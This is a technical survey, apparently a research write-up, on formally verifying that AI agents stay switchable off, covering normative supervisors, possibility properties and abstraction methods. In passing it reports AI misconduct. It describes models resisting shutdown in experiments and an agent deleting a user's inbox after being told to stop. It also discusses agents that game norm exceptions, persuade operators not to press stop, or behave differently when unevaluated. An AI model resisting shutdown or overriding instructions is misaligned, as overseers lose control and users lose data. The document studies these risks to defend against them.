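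Governatori also conjectures that the paradox affects any logic that treats an act as permitted if it occurs in some state that counts as legal. Normative temporal logic avoids the paradox if the modeller keeps the original violation forbidden even when a repair follows. If a run that cuts the channel and reports it instead counts as compliant, P_N F cut becomes true, and any rule that begins "if the agent may cut the channel" applies. An excused violation therefore needs its own status. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) addresses known problems of norms and time by combining a temporal and a deontic logic in answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

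### Normative supervisors for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Developers can subtract reward for each violation of a norm, but when many norms interact, it may be hard to determine which actions are violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a normative supervisor to determine this. The supervisor is a program that translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions, such as a permission to turn right at a red light if this is safe. A theorem prover then determines whether the rules forbid an action.

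The supervisor can block forbidden actions while the agent runs, or penalize them during training. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. In one version of the training, the agent chooses the action with the best expected compliance and uses the game score only to break ties.

Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Eating the ghost is worth 200 points, but the norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

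| Training | Supervisor blocks actions in play | Games won | Average score | Average ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| with penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| with penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone removed about five sixths of the violations. Blocking removed all of them but made an agent that had not trained for it play very badly, because the supervisor intervenes only when a forbidden action is imminent. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there and then has to turn back. Combining the two methods worked best, leaving one violation, a collision with the ghost just as Pac-Man ate the pellet that turns ghosts blue. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the agents trained with penalties played exactly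 like the ordinary agent.

The method does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent can choose between a, b and c. It ought to do a, and if it does not do a, it ought to do b. The obligation to do a forbids both b and c, so they incur the same penalty and the agent has no reason to prefer b, the repair, to c. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates.

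Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, rank violations in a similar way. Each ethical property has a priority, and their program prefers the action that violates fewer properties at the highest priority where the two actions' counts differ. Lying to an attacker about where somebody is violates truthfulness, but telling the truth endangers a life, and protecting life has a higher priority. The program therefore prefers the lie but still records it as a violation. In Neufeld's example, b breaks one norm and c breaks two. If each norm is a separate property, the program prefers b.

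An engineer who wants to certify such a comparison on an abstract model again needs both an upper bound on the preferred action's violations and a lower bound on the alternative's. If the preferred action is still better under these bounds, it is also better under the true numbers. Drechsler and Plump stress that their guarantee depends on how someone has described the situation. If the description classifies a manipulative message as honest, the program may recommend it.

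Exceptions create a further problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). An agent can learn to create the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. For example, if an agent may delete other people's files only when the disk is full, it might fill the disk so that it can delete them. Every run can then comply with the rules, so a checker that looks for violations finds none. To detect this, the designer has to add a norm about how the exception may arise.

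### Learned reasons and audits of classifiers

Someone still has to write the norms that a supervisor enforces. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), the agent instead learns them from feedback. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It can push people into the water by colliding with them, and people can also fall in on their own and drown if it doesn't help them. When the agent ignores someone in the water, a "moral judge" corrects it, and it adds the rule that a person in the water is a reason for a rescue. It can also learn which of two rules takes priority when it cannot follow both.

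Dargasz uses a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, to enforce the ban on pushing people off the bridge. The duty to rescue requires the agent to achieve something, so the agent trains for it as a separate task. In initial experiments, a prototype learned such rules from feedback and acted on them, though the tests also revealed limitations. The architecture relies on the judge giving good feedback. An agent might learn to push somebody off the bridge to reach a drowning person, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable.

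Other work derives obligations from the agent's own objectives. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose Expected Act Utilitarianism, a logic for determining what a learning agent ought to do, where its behaviour conflicts with those obligations, and how to change its policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the same logic and describes outcomes in a probabilistic temporal logic, so existing model checkers can help analyse the obligations.

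Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build an abstract model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then check the model with temporal logic. If such an abstraction merges actions with different statuses, the checker must use both labels to avoid certifying a requirement that the system violates. Even then, a permission in the model may not exist in the real system.

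Priya and Rao apply deontic and temporal logic to two existing classifiers, one (COMPAS) that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and one that makes loan decisions. They write norms for each system as a whole, such as a ban on using sensitive features in predictions, and use a theorem prover to test them against properties derived from the data and the systems' predictions. Both systems violated some norms of fairness and non-discrimination and satisfied others. The method also returns counterexamples, which a developer can use to find the cause of a violation. But a norm that a system satisfies on the available data may still fail for new applicants.

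## Whether shutdown should be written as a possibility at all

AG EF off is the most direct way to write "it must always be possible to switch the agent off", but an over-approximating model can satisfy it even when the real system does not. An operator might then ask whether the formula expresses what they want. Lamport argues in *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) that possibility claims may tell us nothing about a system and are mainly useful for checking models.

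### Lamport's objection

In his published notes on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport gives the example of a cash machine. The customer wants the machine to pay out whenever they press the right buttons, which is a condition on every run. Saying that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money doesn't express this, because even someone without an account could get money out if a medium-sized meteorite hit the machine.

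AG EF off has the same weakness. Suppose a modeller adds power failures to the model of the file-deleting agent, so that every state, including 1D and 0D, has a step to off. AG EF off is then true, even though an operator at 1D has no way to shut the agent down and must wait for a power failure.

Lamport thinks people use possibility claims partly because of the logics they work in. Process algebras, which are formalisms for concurrent systems, can typically express safety but not liveness. People who can't state that a system must do something may state that it might do it instead.

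Lamport does see a use for possibility claims in testing models. A model of a cash machine, for example, includes its user, and the model is wrong if that user can never press a button. A modeller should therefore check that the model allows every event the system cannot prevent. He came to this view after learning that Bob Kurshan regularly used a model checker to verify possibility claims. In the 2019 discussion *Checking that all expected values of a variable are seen*, someone asked how to check that a model of a hardware state machine can reach all its states, and Lamport told them to read his paper.

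### When the agent can remove the option

Lamport's argument works for the cash machine because the machine cannot stop people from pressing its buttons. If people can't press them in the model, the model is wrong. The file-deleting agent, however, can kill the channel that carries stop orders. Whether an order can still arrive therefore depends on the agent, so checking this possibility tests the agent as well as the model.

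Emerson and Halpern (1986) defend possibility claims more generally in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, a reply to an earlier paper by Lamport. They agree that conditions on every run are generally adequate for verifying an existing program, but argue that a complete specification of a program with free choices must also ensure that the paths for those choices exist. If an operator specifies only that every stop request the agent receives must lead to off, a developer can meet the specification with an agent that has no stop channel. Emerson and Halpern's logic CTL* allows A or E in front of any condition on runs, so a specification can include both kinds of requirement.

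Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, takes a middle position in *Proving What's Possible* (2026). His favourite possibility requirement comes from a man who could not shut down his computer because the system preferences kept interrupting the shutdown. Wayne finds such requirements less useful than safety and liveness, and mostly uses them to check his own specifications. But he suspects he rarely notices them in systems because his tools cannot verify them.

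A defender of Lamport could move the trigger from the agent to the operator and write AG (pressed → AF off), where "pressed" means that the operator has pressed stop. If the operator presses stop at 1D, the agent continues to 0D and never reaches off, so this universal requirement fails and exposes the dead channel. This works only if the model lets the operator press stop at 1D, and Lamport recommends checking that a model allows this kind of possibility. But if the agent can delete the stop app from the operator's phone, it can prevent the press too. The operator's ability to press stop is then a requirement on the agent as well as a check on the model.

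### Four ways to write the requirement

To compare the options, let "asked" be true in a state where a stop request has reached the agent. An agent that obeys at once goes from that state to off.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual response | AG (asked → AF off) | Every request the agent receives eventually leads to off. |
| Prompt response | AG (asked → AF≤n off) | Every request the agent receives leads to off within n steps. |
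| Open option | AG EF off | Off always remains reachable. |
| Operator control | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | The operator can always force the agent off. |

Each of these requirements is true of some agents that an operator would reject:

| Agent | Eventual response | Prompt response | Open option | Operator control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its channel is dead from the start. | true | true | false | false |
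| It obeys every request it receives, but may kill its channel. | true | true | false | false |
| It may ignore any request. | false | false | true | false |
| It may ignore any request, but the operator can cut its power. | false | false | true | true |
| It obeys, but only after deleting its last file. | true | false | true | true |
| It switches itself off at once. | true | true | true | true |

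An agent with a dead channel satisfies both response requirements vacuously, because it never receives a request. The agent that finishes its deletions first fails prompt response if more than n steps may remain, but it passes the other three requirements. The two agents that may ignore requests come from the shutdown game, one from the version with only a button and the other from the version with a cut-off.

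The power switch gives the operator control without making the agent obedient. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, could not use her phone to stop the autonomous agent OpenClaw from deleting her inbox and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to Tom's Hardware, she had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She twice ordered it to stop, then killed its processes at the machine.

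The off state was reachable throughout, and Yue could force it by going to the computer. If the agent received her orders, it violated prompt response for any limit shorter than the time she took to reach the computer. It did not violate eventual response on that run, because she eventually switched it off. If the agent never received the orders, it violated neither response requirement, even though it was deleting her email against her instructions.

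An agent that sometimes crashes and has a dead channel satisfies both prompt response and the open option, because it receives no requests and a crash could turn it off at any time. The specification therefore has to mention the channel. It also needs a separate requirement about the task, since an agent that switches itself off at once satisfies all four.

### An invariant and a witness

AG EF off follows from two claims that are easier to check:

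1. **Invariant.** In every reachable state, the channel is live or the agent is off: AG (live ∨ off).
2. **Witness.** Every state with a live channel has a step to off.

To see why, take any reachable state. By the invariant, the agent is off there or its channel is live. If the agent is off, EF off is true because F includes the present. If the channel is live, EF off is true because the witness gives a step to off. Since this holds for every reachable state, AG EF off is true.

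The invariant is a universal requirement, so an over-approximating model can certify it. The witness has to come from the concrete system, but an engineer can check it without searching for paths. In the file-deleting agent, one rule provides the step to the off state whenever the channel is live, so the engineer can confirm the witness from that rule for any number of files.

This restatement should be acceptable to Lamport, who classifies the claim that an action is always enabled as a safety property. Wayne notes that TLA+ and Alloy, the formalisms he mainly uses, have no built-in possibility operator. He can test EF off by asking a checker to verify "never off" and looking for a counterexample, but this trick does not work for AG EF off. An ordinary invariant checker can handle the restatement, because the invariant and the witness are both conditions on single states.

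The restatement also prevents the false certificate that the three-state model produces. Unlike AG EF off, the invariant mentions "live", which holds in some of the states merged into "work" but not in others. The checker therefore cannot confirm the invariant under the labelling rule of Dams and colleagues.

Now suppose the engineer keeps the channel status and uses the abstract states "live", "dead" and "off". The concrete step 2L → 1D becomes live → dead, and the checker reports a violation. The shortest abstract counterexample, live → dead, is spurious because the agent starts in 3L and cannot kill its channel there. But the path one step longer, live → live → dead, matches the real path 3L → 2L → 1D.

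If a supervisor blocks the step that kills the channel, the abstract model has only the states "live" and "off". The model then certifies the invariant for any number of files, and the invariant and the witness together prove AG EF off.

An agent that may ignore requests can still satisfy both claims, because its step to off may depend on its cooperation. To give the operator control, the specification needs three claims:

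- The channel is live or the agent is off.
- While the channel is live, the operator can send a request that reaches the agent in the next step, whatever the agent does.
- Every request that reaches the agent leads to off within n steps.

From any live state, the operator can then force the agent off within n + 1 steps by sending a request. This combines two requirements, Lamport's that a request get a response and the other that the option stay open. An over-approximation can certify the first and last claims. If the model records when the operator presses stop, the over-approximation can also certify that every press gets through while the channel is live. The engineer then only has to check on the real interface that the operator can press stop.

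### When off is several steps away

Some agents satisfy AG EF off even though some of their live states have no direct step to off. If an agent reads its stop channel only after its last deletion, a state with k files left is k + 1 steps from off. The witness is then a rule for choosing steps: delete a file while any remain, then switch off. Each step reduces the distance to off by one, so the rule reaches off from any k.

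Lamport gives a general method of this kind. The engineer selects some of the system's allowed steps as helpful and proves two things:

1. If the system eventually takes only helpful steps, and keeps taking them while it can, it reaches the goal again and again.
2. Every finite beginning of a run can continue in this way.

It follows that the goal always remains possible, even if the real system never chooses the helpful steps.

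In Lamport's example, x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by one in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by one. To show that y = 17 always remains possible, he selects the steps that move x towards 0 and then y towards 17. Proving that these steps eventually lead to y = 17, which is a liveness property, therefore proves the possibility property that the system can always reach it.

Lamport proves that the method is relatively complete, meaning that it can prove every true claim of this form if the engineer can prove the necessary facts about states and steps. His proof uses "the goal is some finite number of steps away" as the invariant and the steps that reduce this number as the witness, so both exist whenever AG EF off is true. But this invariant may be as hard to certify as AG EF off itself. The restatement saves work when a simpler fact, such as a live channel, guarantees a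 path to off.

The whole specification must also permit a run that contains the path. If a modeller assumes that the agent always finishes its task, the graph still has a step from 3L to off, but no permitted run includes it, because an agent that is off cannot finish. Lamport avoids this problem by requiring the specification to be machine closed, which means that any finite start of a run that follows the step rules can continue into a permitted run. He proves that the usual fairness conditions on allowed steps meet this requirement, but an assumption such as "the agent always finishes" may not.

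### What the shutdown problem asks for

The "shutdown problem" is the task of designing useful agents that accept shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses Elliott Thornley's version, which requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. An older list of requirements by Nate Soares and colleagues also includes repairing broken safety measures and preserving the programmers' ability to shut the agent down.

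These clauses have several logical forms, and some combine more than one:

| Clause | Form | Can an over-approximation certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked. | liveness, or safety with a deadline | yes |
| Do not disable the stop channel. | safety | yes |
| Do not press the button yourself. | safety | yes |
| Do not make a request more or less likely. | comparison of probabilities | only with suitable bounds |
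| Finish the task unless asked to stop. | liveness | yes |
| Pursue goals competently. | comparison with other possible behaviour | only with suitable bounds |
| Repair a broken stop channel. | liveness | yes |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down. | possibility or strategic ability | not in general |

Thorstad replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and focuses on circumstances where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. This restriction can make the first clause harder to certify. If "would lead to" means "leads to on every run without a shutdown", the "if" part of the requirement contains an A, and that A becomes an E once negations move inwards. An abstract model might add a harmless run, and the check would then wrongly allow the agent to disobey. An engineer can avoid this by certifying the stronger requirement that the agent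 obey every request.

The clause about prevention covers more than the channel. In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the button alone, or it can lower or raise the probability that someone presses it. An agent that persuades its operator not to press the button lowers that probability but leaves the channel working and the operator's options unchanged. Such an agent can satisfy all four formulas compared above. To detect the persuasion, a model must include probabilities and a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had left the button alone.

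Whether an agent acts "competently" also depends on what its performance is compared with. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Cullen's team measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An agent can therefore get the highest possible score while choosing the short run half the time, even if the longer one offers far more coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax.

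### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

Thorstad drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. The system works in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one. Any dangerous capability should let it escape the weak sandbox and reach a shutdown button. A less capable system cannot reach the button, so it works on a secondary goal its developers set.

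The design depends on an ability requirement, AG (dangerous → ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F off), which means that an agent with a dangerous capability can switch itself off. Operator control gives this ability to a person instead. Conitzer also wants the shutdown to be quick and to have little effect on the world. Both are safety properties if the deadline is fixed and the forbidden side effects are listed.

Conitzer suggests giving a system the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. A system whose goal is only to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, and one with only the goal of being off might achieve it destructively, for example by blowing up the world. AG EF off has a similar gap, because it accepts any path to off, including a destructive one.

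### Motives

Both Thornley and Thorstad ask that the agent not *try* to prevent shutdown requests, which is a requirement on its motives. A transition system does not record motives. At 2L, the file-deleting agent may delete the file that holds the channel's configuration because it wants to avoid shutdown, or because that file is next on its list. The step 2L → 1D is the same in both cases. An agent may also try to disable the channel and fail because it lacks permission. A modeller can record such attempts and ban them, but the ban then covers accidental ones too.

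Experiments have the same difficulty. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, a Google DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to comply, and all three stopped resisting. This suggests that unclear instructions caused at least some of the resistance, which would be hard to tell from the original runs alone.

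Thornley proves that an agent satisfying six assumptions about its preferences and choices will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down gives the agent evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and that an agent that cares about human preferences may prefer to obey once someone has asked.

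This reply works better for obeying shutdown requests than for not preventing them. In Thorstad's model, a human can ask for shutdown before the agent decides whether to tamper with the button. The file-deleting agent can disable its only channel before anyone has asked, so it may never receive the request that would have changed its mind. The invariant AG (live ∨ off) rules out this step whatever the agent prefers.

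Motives matter most in situations the modeller has overlooked, where a well-motivated agent might still leave the channel alone. But Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right goal and does something else in situations its developers did not evaluate.

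## Whether an abstraction can be made to carry possibility claims

Restating AG EF off as an invariant and a witness works if an engineer can find a simple fact, such as a live channel, that guarantees a path to off. A more informative abstract model could let the checker establish AG EF off directly, but it would have to distinguish steps the agent can actually take from steps that appear only because the modeller merged states.

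Existential abstraction represents steps the system can really take and steps that reflect only the modeller's ignorance in the same way, so the second kind can be mistaken for real options. This is the one reason over-approximations gave false certificates for AG EF off, generalized noninterference, ignorance and permission, each of which contains a "there is".

### May-transitions and must-transitions

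The usual repair gives the abstract model two kinds of step. A may-transition from a to b, the ordinary step of existential abstraction, requires only that some concrete state merged into a has a step to some state merged into b. A must-transition requires that every concrete state merged into a has such a step. Dams and colleagues use two transition relations of this kind. Their example of a requirement that needs both is that a reset state can always still be reached, which has the same form as AG EF off.

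The checker uses may-transitions for "all" claims and must-transitions for "some" claims. It can then give three answers:

| Formula | True at an abstract state if | False at an abstract state if |
|---|---|---|
| AX p | p is true after every may-transition | p is false after some must-transition |
| EX p | p is true after some must-transition | p is false after every may-transition |

In all other cases the answer is "unknown". Both "true" and "false" carry over to the concrete system, whereas with an ordinary over-approximation only "true" carries over for universal requirements and only "false" for existential ones.

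To see why this works for AG EF off, suppose that every abstract state reachable by may-transitions has a path of must-transitions to off. If the agent can reach a state s, its path to s maps to a path of may-transitions ending at the abstract state a that contains s. So there is a path of must-transitions from a to off. Since s is merged into a, the agent can step from s to some state merged into the next abstract state on that path, from there to a state merged into the one after it, and so on until it reaches off.

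### The file-deleting agent again

In the model with the states "work", "done" and "off", work → off is not a must-transition, because 1D has no step to off. Nor is done → off, because 0D has no such step either. The checker cannot confirm EF off at "work" without a must-transition, or refute it while a may-transition to off exists. It therefore returns "unknown" for AG EF off, where the ordinary over-approximation wrongly gave "true".

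| Abstract states | Must-transitions | AG EF off |
|---|---|---|
| work, done, off | done → done, off → off | unknown |
| live, dead, off | live → live, live → off, dead → dead, off → off | unknown |
| live, off (channel-killing step removed) | live → live, live → off, off → off | true |

Keeping the channel status makes live → off a must-transition, because 3L, 2L, 1L and 0L all have a step to off. EF off is now true at "live" and false at "dead". The overall answer is still "unknown", because only 2L has a step to a dead state. This makes live → dead only a may-transition, so the checker cannot determine from the model whether the agent ever reaches a dead state. The engineer can resolve this by searching for a matching concrete path, and 3L → 2L → 1D confirms the violation. Alternatively, keeping 3L and 2L as separate abstract states makes both steps of this path must-transitions, and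 the checker then returns "false" without that search.

If a supervisor blocks the step that kills the channel, two abstract states are enough to certify AG EF off for any number of files. The must-transition from "live" to "off" corresponds to the witness in the previous section, and the absence of a may-transition to "dead" corresponds to the invariant.

The channel status still matters after this repair. The blocked step makes 1D unreachable, but an engineer who derives the abstract model from the program text may not know this. A must-transition has to hold in every merged state, including unreachable ones. If "work" still includes 1D, work → off is therefore not a must-transition, and the answer stays "unknown".

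### Must-transitions into sets of states

Splitting an abstract state normally makes a model more informative, but it can remove must-transitions. In the model with "live", "dead" and "off", the formula EX live is true at "live", because every live state can step to a live state. Suppose "live" is split into "many" (3L and 2L) and "few" (1L and 0L). The only live successor of 3L is 2L, which is in "many", and the only live successor of 2L is 1L, which is in "few". Neither "many" nor "few" contains a successor of both, so EX live changes from true to unknown at "many".

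In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan solve this by letting a must-transition lead to a set of abstract states. Every state in "many" has a step into the set {many, few}. The checker may use such a transition to confirm EX p if p is true in every member of the set, so EX live is true again. Their framework also covers games in which two players take turns and preserves claims about what either player can force.

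The number of possible target sets grows exponentially with the number of abstract states. Shoham and Grumberg (2006), in *3-Valued Abstraction*, avoid listing them all. Their checker looks for a must-transition only when evaluating the formula requires one, and tests whether every state merged into the abstract state has a step into the set where the rest of the formula is already true. The running time then grows with the square of the number of abstract states times the length of the formula, for a logic that can express AG EF off.

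Shoham and Grumberg also found that ordinary may-transitions lose information when abstract states overlap. Suppose the only next state has a live channel and an intact backup. One abstract state records only the channel, and another records only the backup. The checker can confirm AX live if the only may-transition goes to the first abstract state, and AX backup if it goes to the second. Including both transitions makes each formula unknown, so no choice of ordinary may-transitions confirms both. They therefore let the model include several over-approximations of the same steps, so that the checker can use whichever one suits the formula.

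### True claims that no finite model of this kind certifies

An engineer who uses sound must-transitions will never certify a false claim, but may be unable to certify a true one, however finely they split the states. In *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, Dams and Namjoshi (2004) prove that for each framework that uses simulation, bisimulation, may- and must-transitions, or related mixed and three-valued models, some infinite system satisfies a requirement that no finite abstract model can establish.

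One of their examples is a program with a single integer x, which can start at any value. Each step raises or lowers x by one. EF (x = 0) is true from every starting value, because the program can always count towards zero. Suppose a finite abstract model with N states certified this:

1. Every initial abstract state would have a path of must-transitions to a state labelled "x = 0". Cutting out any loops would leave at most N − 1 steps.
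2. Every starting value belongs to an initial abstract state, and the program could copy that state's path step by step.
3. The program could therefore reach zero within N − 1 steps from every starting value.
4. But from x = N it needs N steps, so no such model exists.

Adding fairness conditions does not help, because the problem is the length of a finite path. Purely universal requirements are easier, because simulation with fairness conditions is enough to give every true one a finite abstract model. The variant function k similarly let the three-state model certify "eventually done or off".

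The same argument applies to an agent that reads its stop channel only after its last deletion. With k files left, the agent is k + 1 steps from off. AG EF off is true, but if the starting number of files is unspecified, no finite model with ordinary must-transitions certifies it. Such a model exists for exactly thirty million files, but it needs more than thirty million abstract states.

A deadline, which most operators would want anyway, removes this obstacle. If off is always reachable within m steps, the engineer can merge states that are the same distance from off, which gives at most m + 1 abstract states. Every state at distance d has a step to a state at distance d − 1, so the model has the must-transitions needed to certify AG EF≤m off. For an agent that reads its channel after every tenth deletion and after the last one, about a dozen abstract states are enough for any number of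 files.

Dams and Namjoshi also propose a framework that can handle unbounded distances. Its main addition is a focus step, which splits an abstract state into cases during the proof. For the integer program, the state "any integer" splits into "x = 0" and "x ≠ 0". The second case has a must-transition back to "any integer", and a fairness condition rules out repeating this loop forever. Dams and Namjoshi prove that every true requirement in a broad class, which includes all of CTL, has a finite model of this kind. For CTL, the model's size is proportional to the length of the formula.

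This theorem helps an engineer less than it may seem to. Dams and Namjoshi build the finite model almost entirely from the requirement and use very little of the program. The engineer still has to show that the program refines the model, and their proof does this using a winning strategy that already shows the program satisfies the requirement.

### Abstracting the program and the requirement together

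Namjoshi (2003), in *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, had earlier proposed combining the program with the requirement before abstracting. Each state of the combined graph pairs a program state with the part of the requirement still to be checked, so the graph shows where the requirement uses "all" and where it uses "some". At "all" points, the method weakens the transition relation by including every step that any merged state has. At "some" points, it strengthens the relation by keeping only the steps that all merged states share.

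Namjoshi's example uses the same integer program with the requirement EF (x ≥ 0). Merge all the negative numbers into one state, "negative". Adding one to −1 gives a non-negative number, but adding one to −5 gives another negative number. No single target works for all negative numbers, and no finite splitting of them solves the problem. Two additions do:

- **Choice predicates** divide the merged states according to the step they should take. If x is −1, adding one leads to "non-negative", and if x is below −1, it leads back to "negative".
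- **A rank function** measures progress. Here it is essentially −x, which falls each time the program adds one, so the loop at "negative" cannot continue forever.

With these additions, Namjoshi proves that the method is complete: whenever a program satisfies a requirement, some finite abstraction of this kind shows it. The abstraction must include exactly the steps its definitions allow, not an approximation that is quicker to compute. The theorem also assumes that any logical question that comes up in constructing the abstraction can be answered, even if no algorithm can answer it. Namjoshi obtains the choice predicates and rank functions from an existing proof that the program satisfies the requirement, so an engineer without such a proof has to find them another way.

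The rank and the choice are easy to find for the agent that reads its channel after the last deletion. The rank is k, and the choice depends on whether more than one file is left. The witness rule of the previous section also uses a rank and a choice. For harder programs, finding them may be most of the work. Namjoshi shows that, even without these additions, an automatic search for predicates always succeeds on finite-state systems, but the resulting model may be very large.

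### The cost for a learned policy

An engineer can read the file-deleting agent's must-transitions from its rules. A learned policy, a neural network that chooses the agent's next action, has no such rules. If the network itself has to carry out stop orders, an engineer can show that live → off is a must-transition only by showing that the network can obey on every input merged into "live", including every file name and message it might have read.

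Verification tools can do this for some small networks. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe methods that take a region of inputs and compute bounds on the network's outputs. Applied to a deterministic policy and the action "switch off", such bounds have three possible results:

| Outputs within the bounds | Conclusion for the whole region |
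|---|---|
| all select "switch off" | must-transition |
| none selects "switch off" | no may-transition |
| some do and some do not | unknown, so split the region and try again |

A deterministic policy takes only one action on each input, so over-approximating its outputs is safe here, and "every merged input has a step to off" is a universal claim about inputs. The difficulty is the amount of splitting required. Marzari and colleagues report that checking a region is NP-hard and may take exponentially many calls to the verifier.

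A designer could instead compute the set of all inputs on which the network chooses a given action, and merge exactly those. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. An approximate tool, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds with no reported error. A probabilistic tool, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Even this small error matters for a must-transition, which is false if a single merged input lacks the step. Leaving out about a tenth of the inputs is safer, because the answer for those inputs is then "unknown".

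Much of the research on learned policies has concerned may-transitions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues compute an over-approximation of the states a policy can reach and check that none is unsafe. Their method needs access to the network's internals, a formal model of the task, and a hand-chosen list of predicates. It can certify that an agent never enters an unsafe state, but not that an option remains available to the agent.

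*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both kinds of set for physical systems that a neural network controls. Working backwards from a target, it over-approximates the set of states from which the system may reach the target and under-approximates the set from which the system must reach it. "Must" is stricter here than in a must-transition, because the system has to reach the target under every possible disturbance.

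To find a must-set, one of their algorithms samples points and keeps those from which the system is sure to reach the target. It then fits a box inside the region these points span and over-approximates the set of states the system can reach from the box. If that set lies inside the target, the algorithm certifies the box.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their algorithms on models of a cart, a car and an aircraft. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger must-sets for the cart but no usable ones for the car or the aircraft, where the new algorithms succeeded. The aircraft model has only six state variables, but computing five steps back took 10 to 20 minutes for the may-sets and between about 90 minutes and five hours for the must-sets. This comparison is rough because the two computations had different targets. For the car, the must-sets were often quicker to compute. Akinwande and colleagues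 say that their must-set methods remain sensitive to the number of dimensions.

Policies that choose at random need a different definition. A language model usually samples its output, and it gives every possible word a positive probability unless unlikely words are cut off. A must-transition to off could therefore exist even if the agent would obey a stop order only once in a billion attempts. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action across all the merged states. A positive lower bound corresponds to a must-transition, and a positive upper bound to a possible may-transition. A designer can require a higher lower bound, such as 99% for obeying a stop order.

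None of this yet extends to large language models. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind these models, as an open problem because their internal operations do not fit the usual methods and their decisions depend on histories of varying length. A designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software outside the network carry out stop orders. Whether live → off is a must-transition then depends only on that software. The network still matters for the invariant because it might disable the channel, but may-transitions are enough to check this. The abstract model can include every action the network's tools permit, and if none of them disables the channel, the engineer needs no guarantee about what the network has learned.

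## Whether a satisfied requirement says anything: vacuity and environment assumptions

Suppose a developer builds a file-deleting agent that never deletes anything. It waits with three files left, a live stop channel and an intact backup, and it switches off when the operator orders it to. It never deletes the backup, never cuts its stop channel and never acts without permission. An over-approximating model can correctly certify all three bans even though the agent is useless.

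A specification therefore also needs a requirement that something happens. "Eventually done or off" rejects the do-nothing agent, because that agent can wait forever without reaching either state. Similarly, developers who block an LLM agent's risky tool calls also count the tasks it still completes, because an agent that did nothing would make no risky calls.

A liveness requirement with a condition can also be empty. For example, the response requirement AG (asked → AF off) is true of an agent whose channel never works, so it is never asked. Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure in 1994, and it is now usually called vacuous satisfaction.

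### Finding the part that makes no difference

A subformula ψ does not affect a requirement φ in a system if replacing ψ with any other formula leaves the truth value of φ unchanged. The system satisfies φ vacuously if φ is true and some subformula does not affect φ. If the channel is dead, "asked" is false in every reachable state, so AF off does not affect the response requirement. The requirement would still be true if we replaced AF off with "the agent eventually deletes the backup".

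Nobody can try every replacement, but Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, found that one is often enough. For the response requirement, their method works as follows:

1. AF off occurs once and is not negated, so a stricter formula in its place can only make the requirement harder to satisfy.
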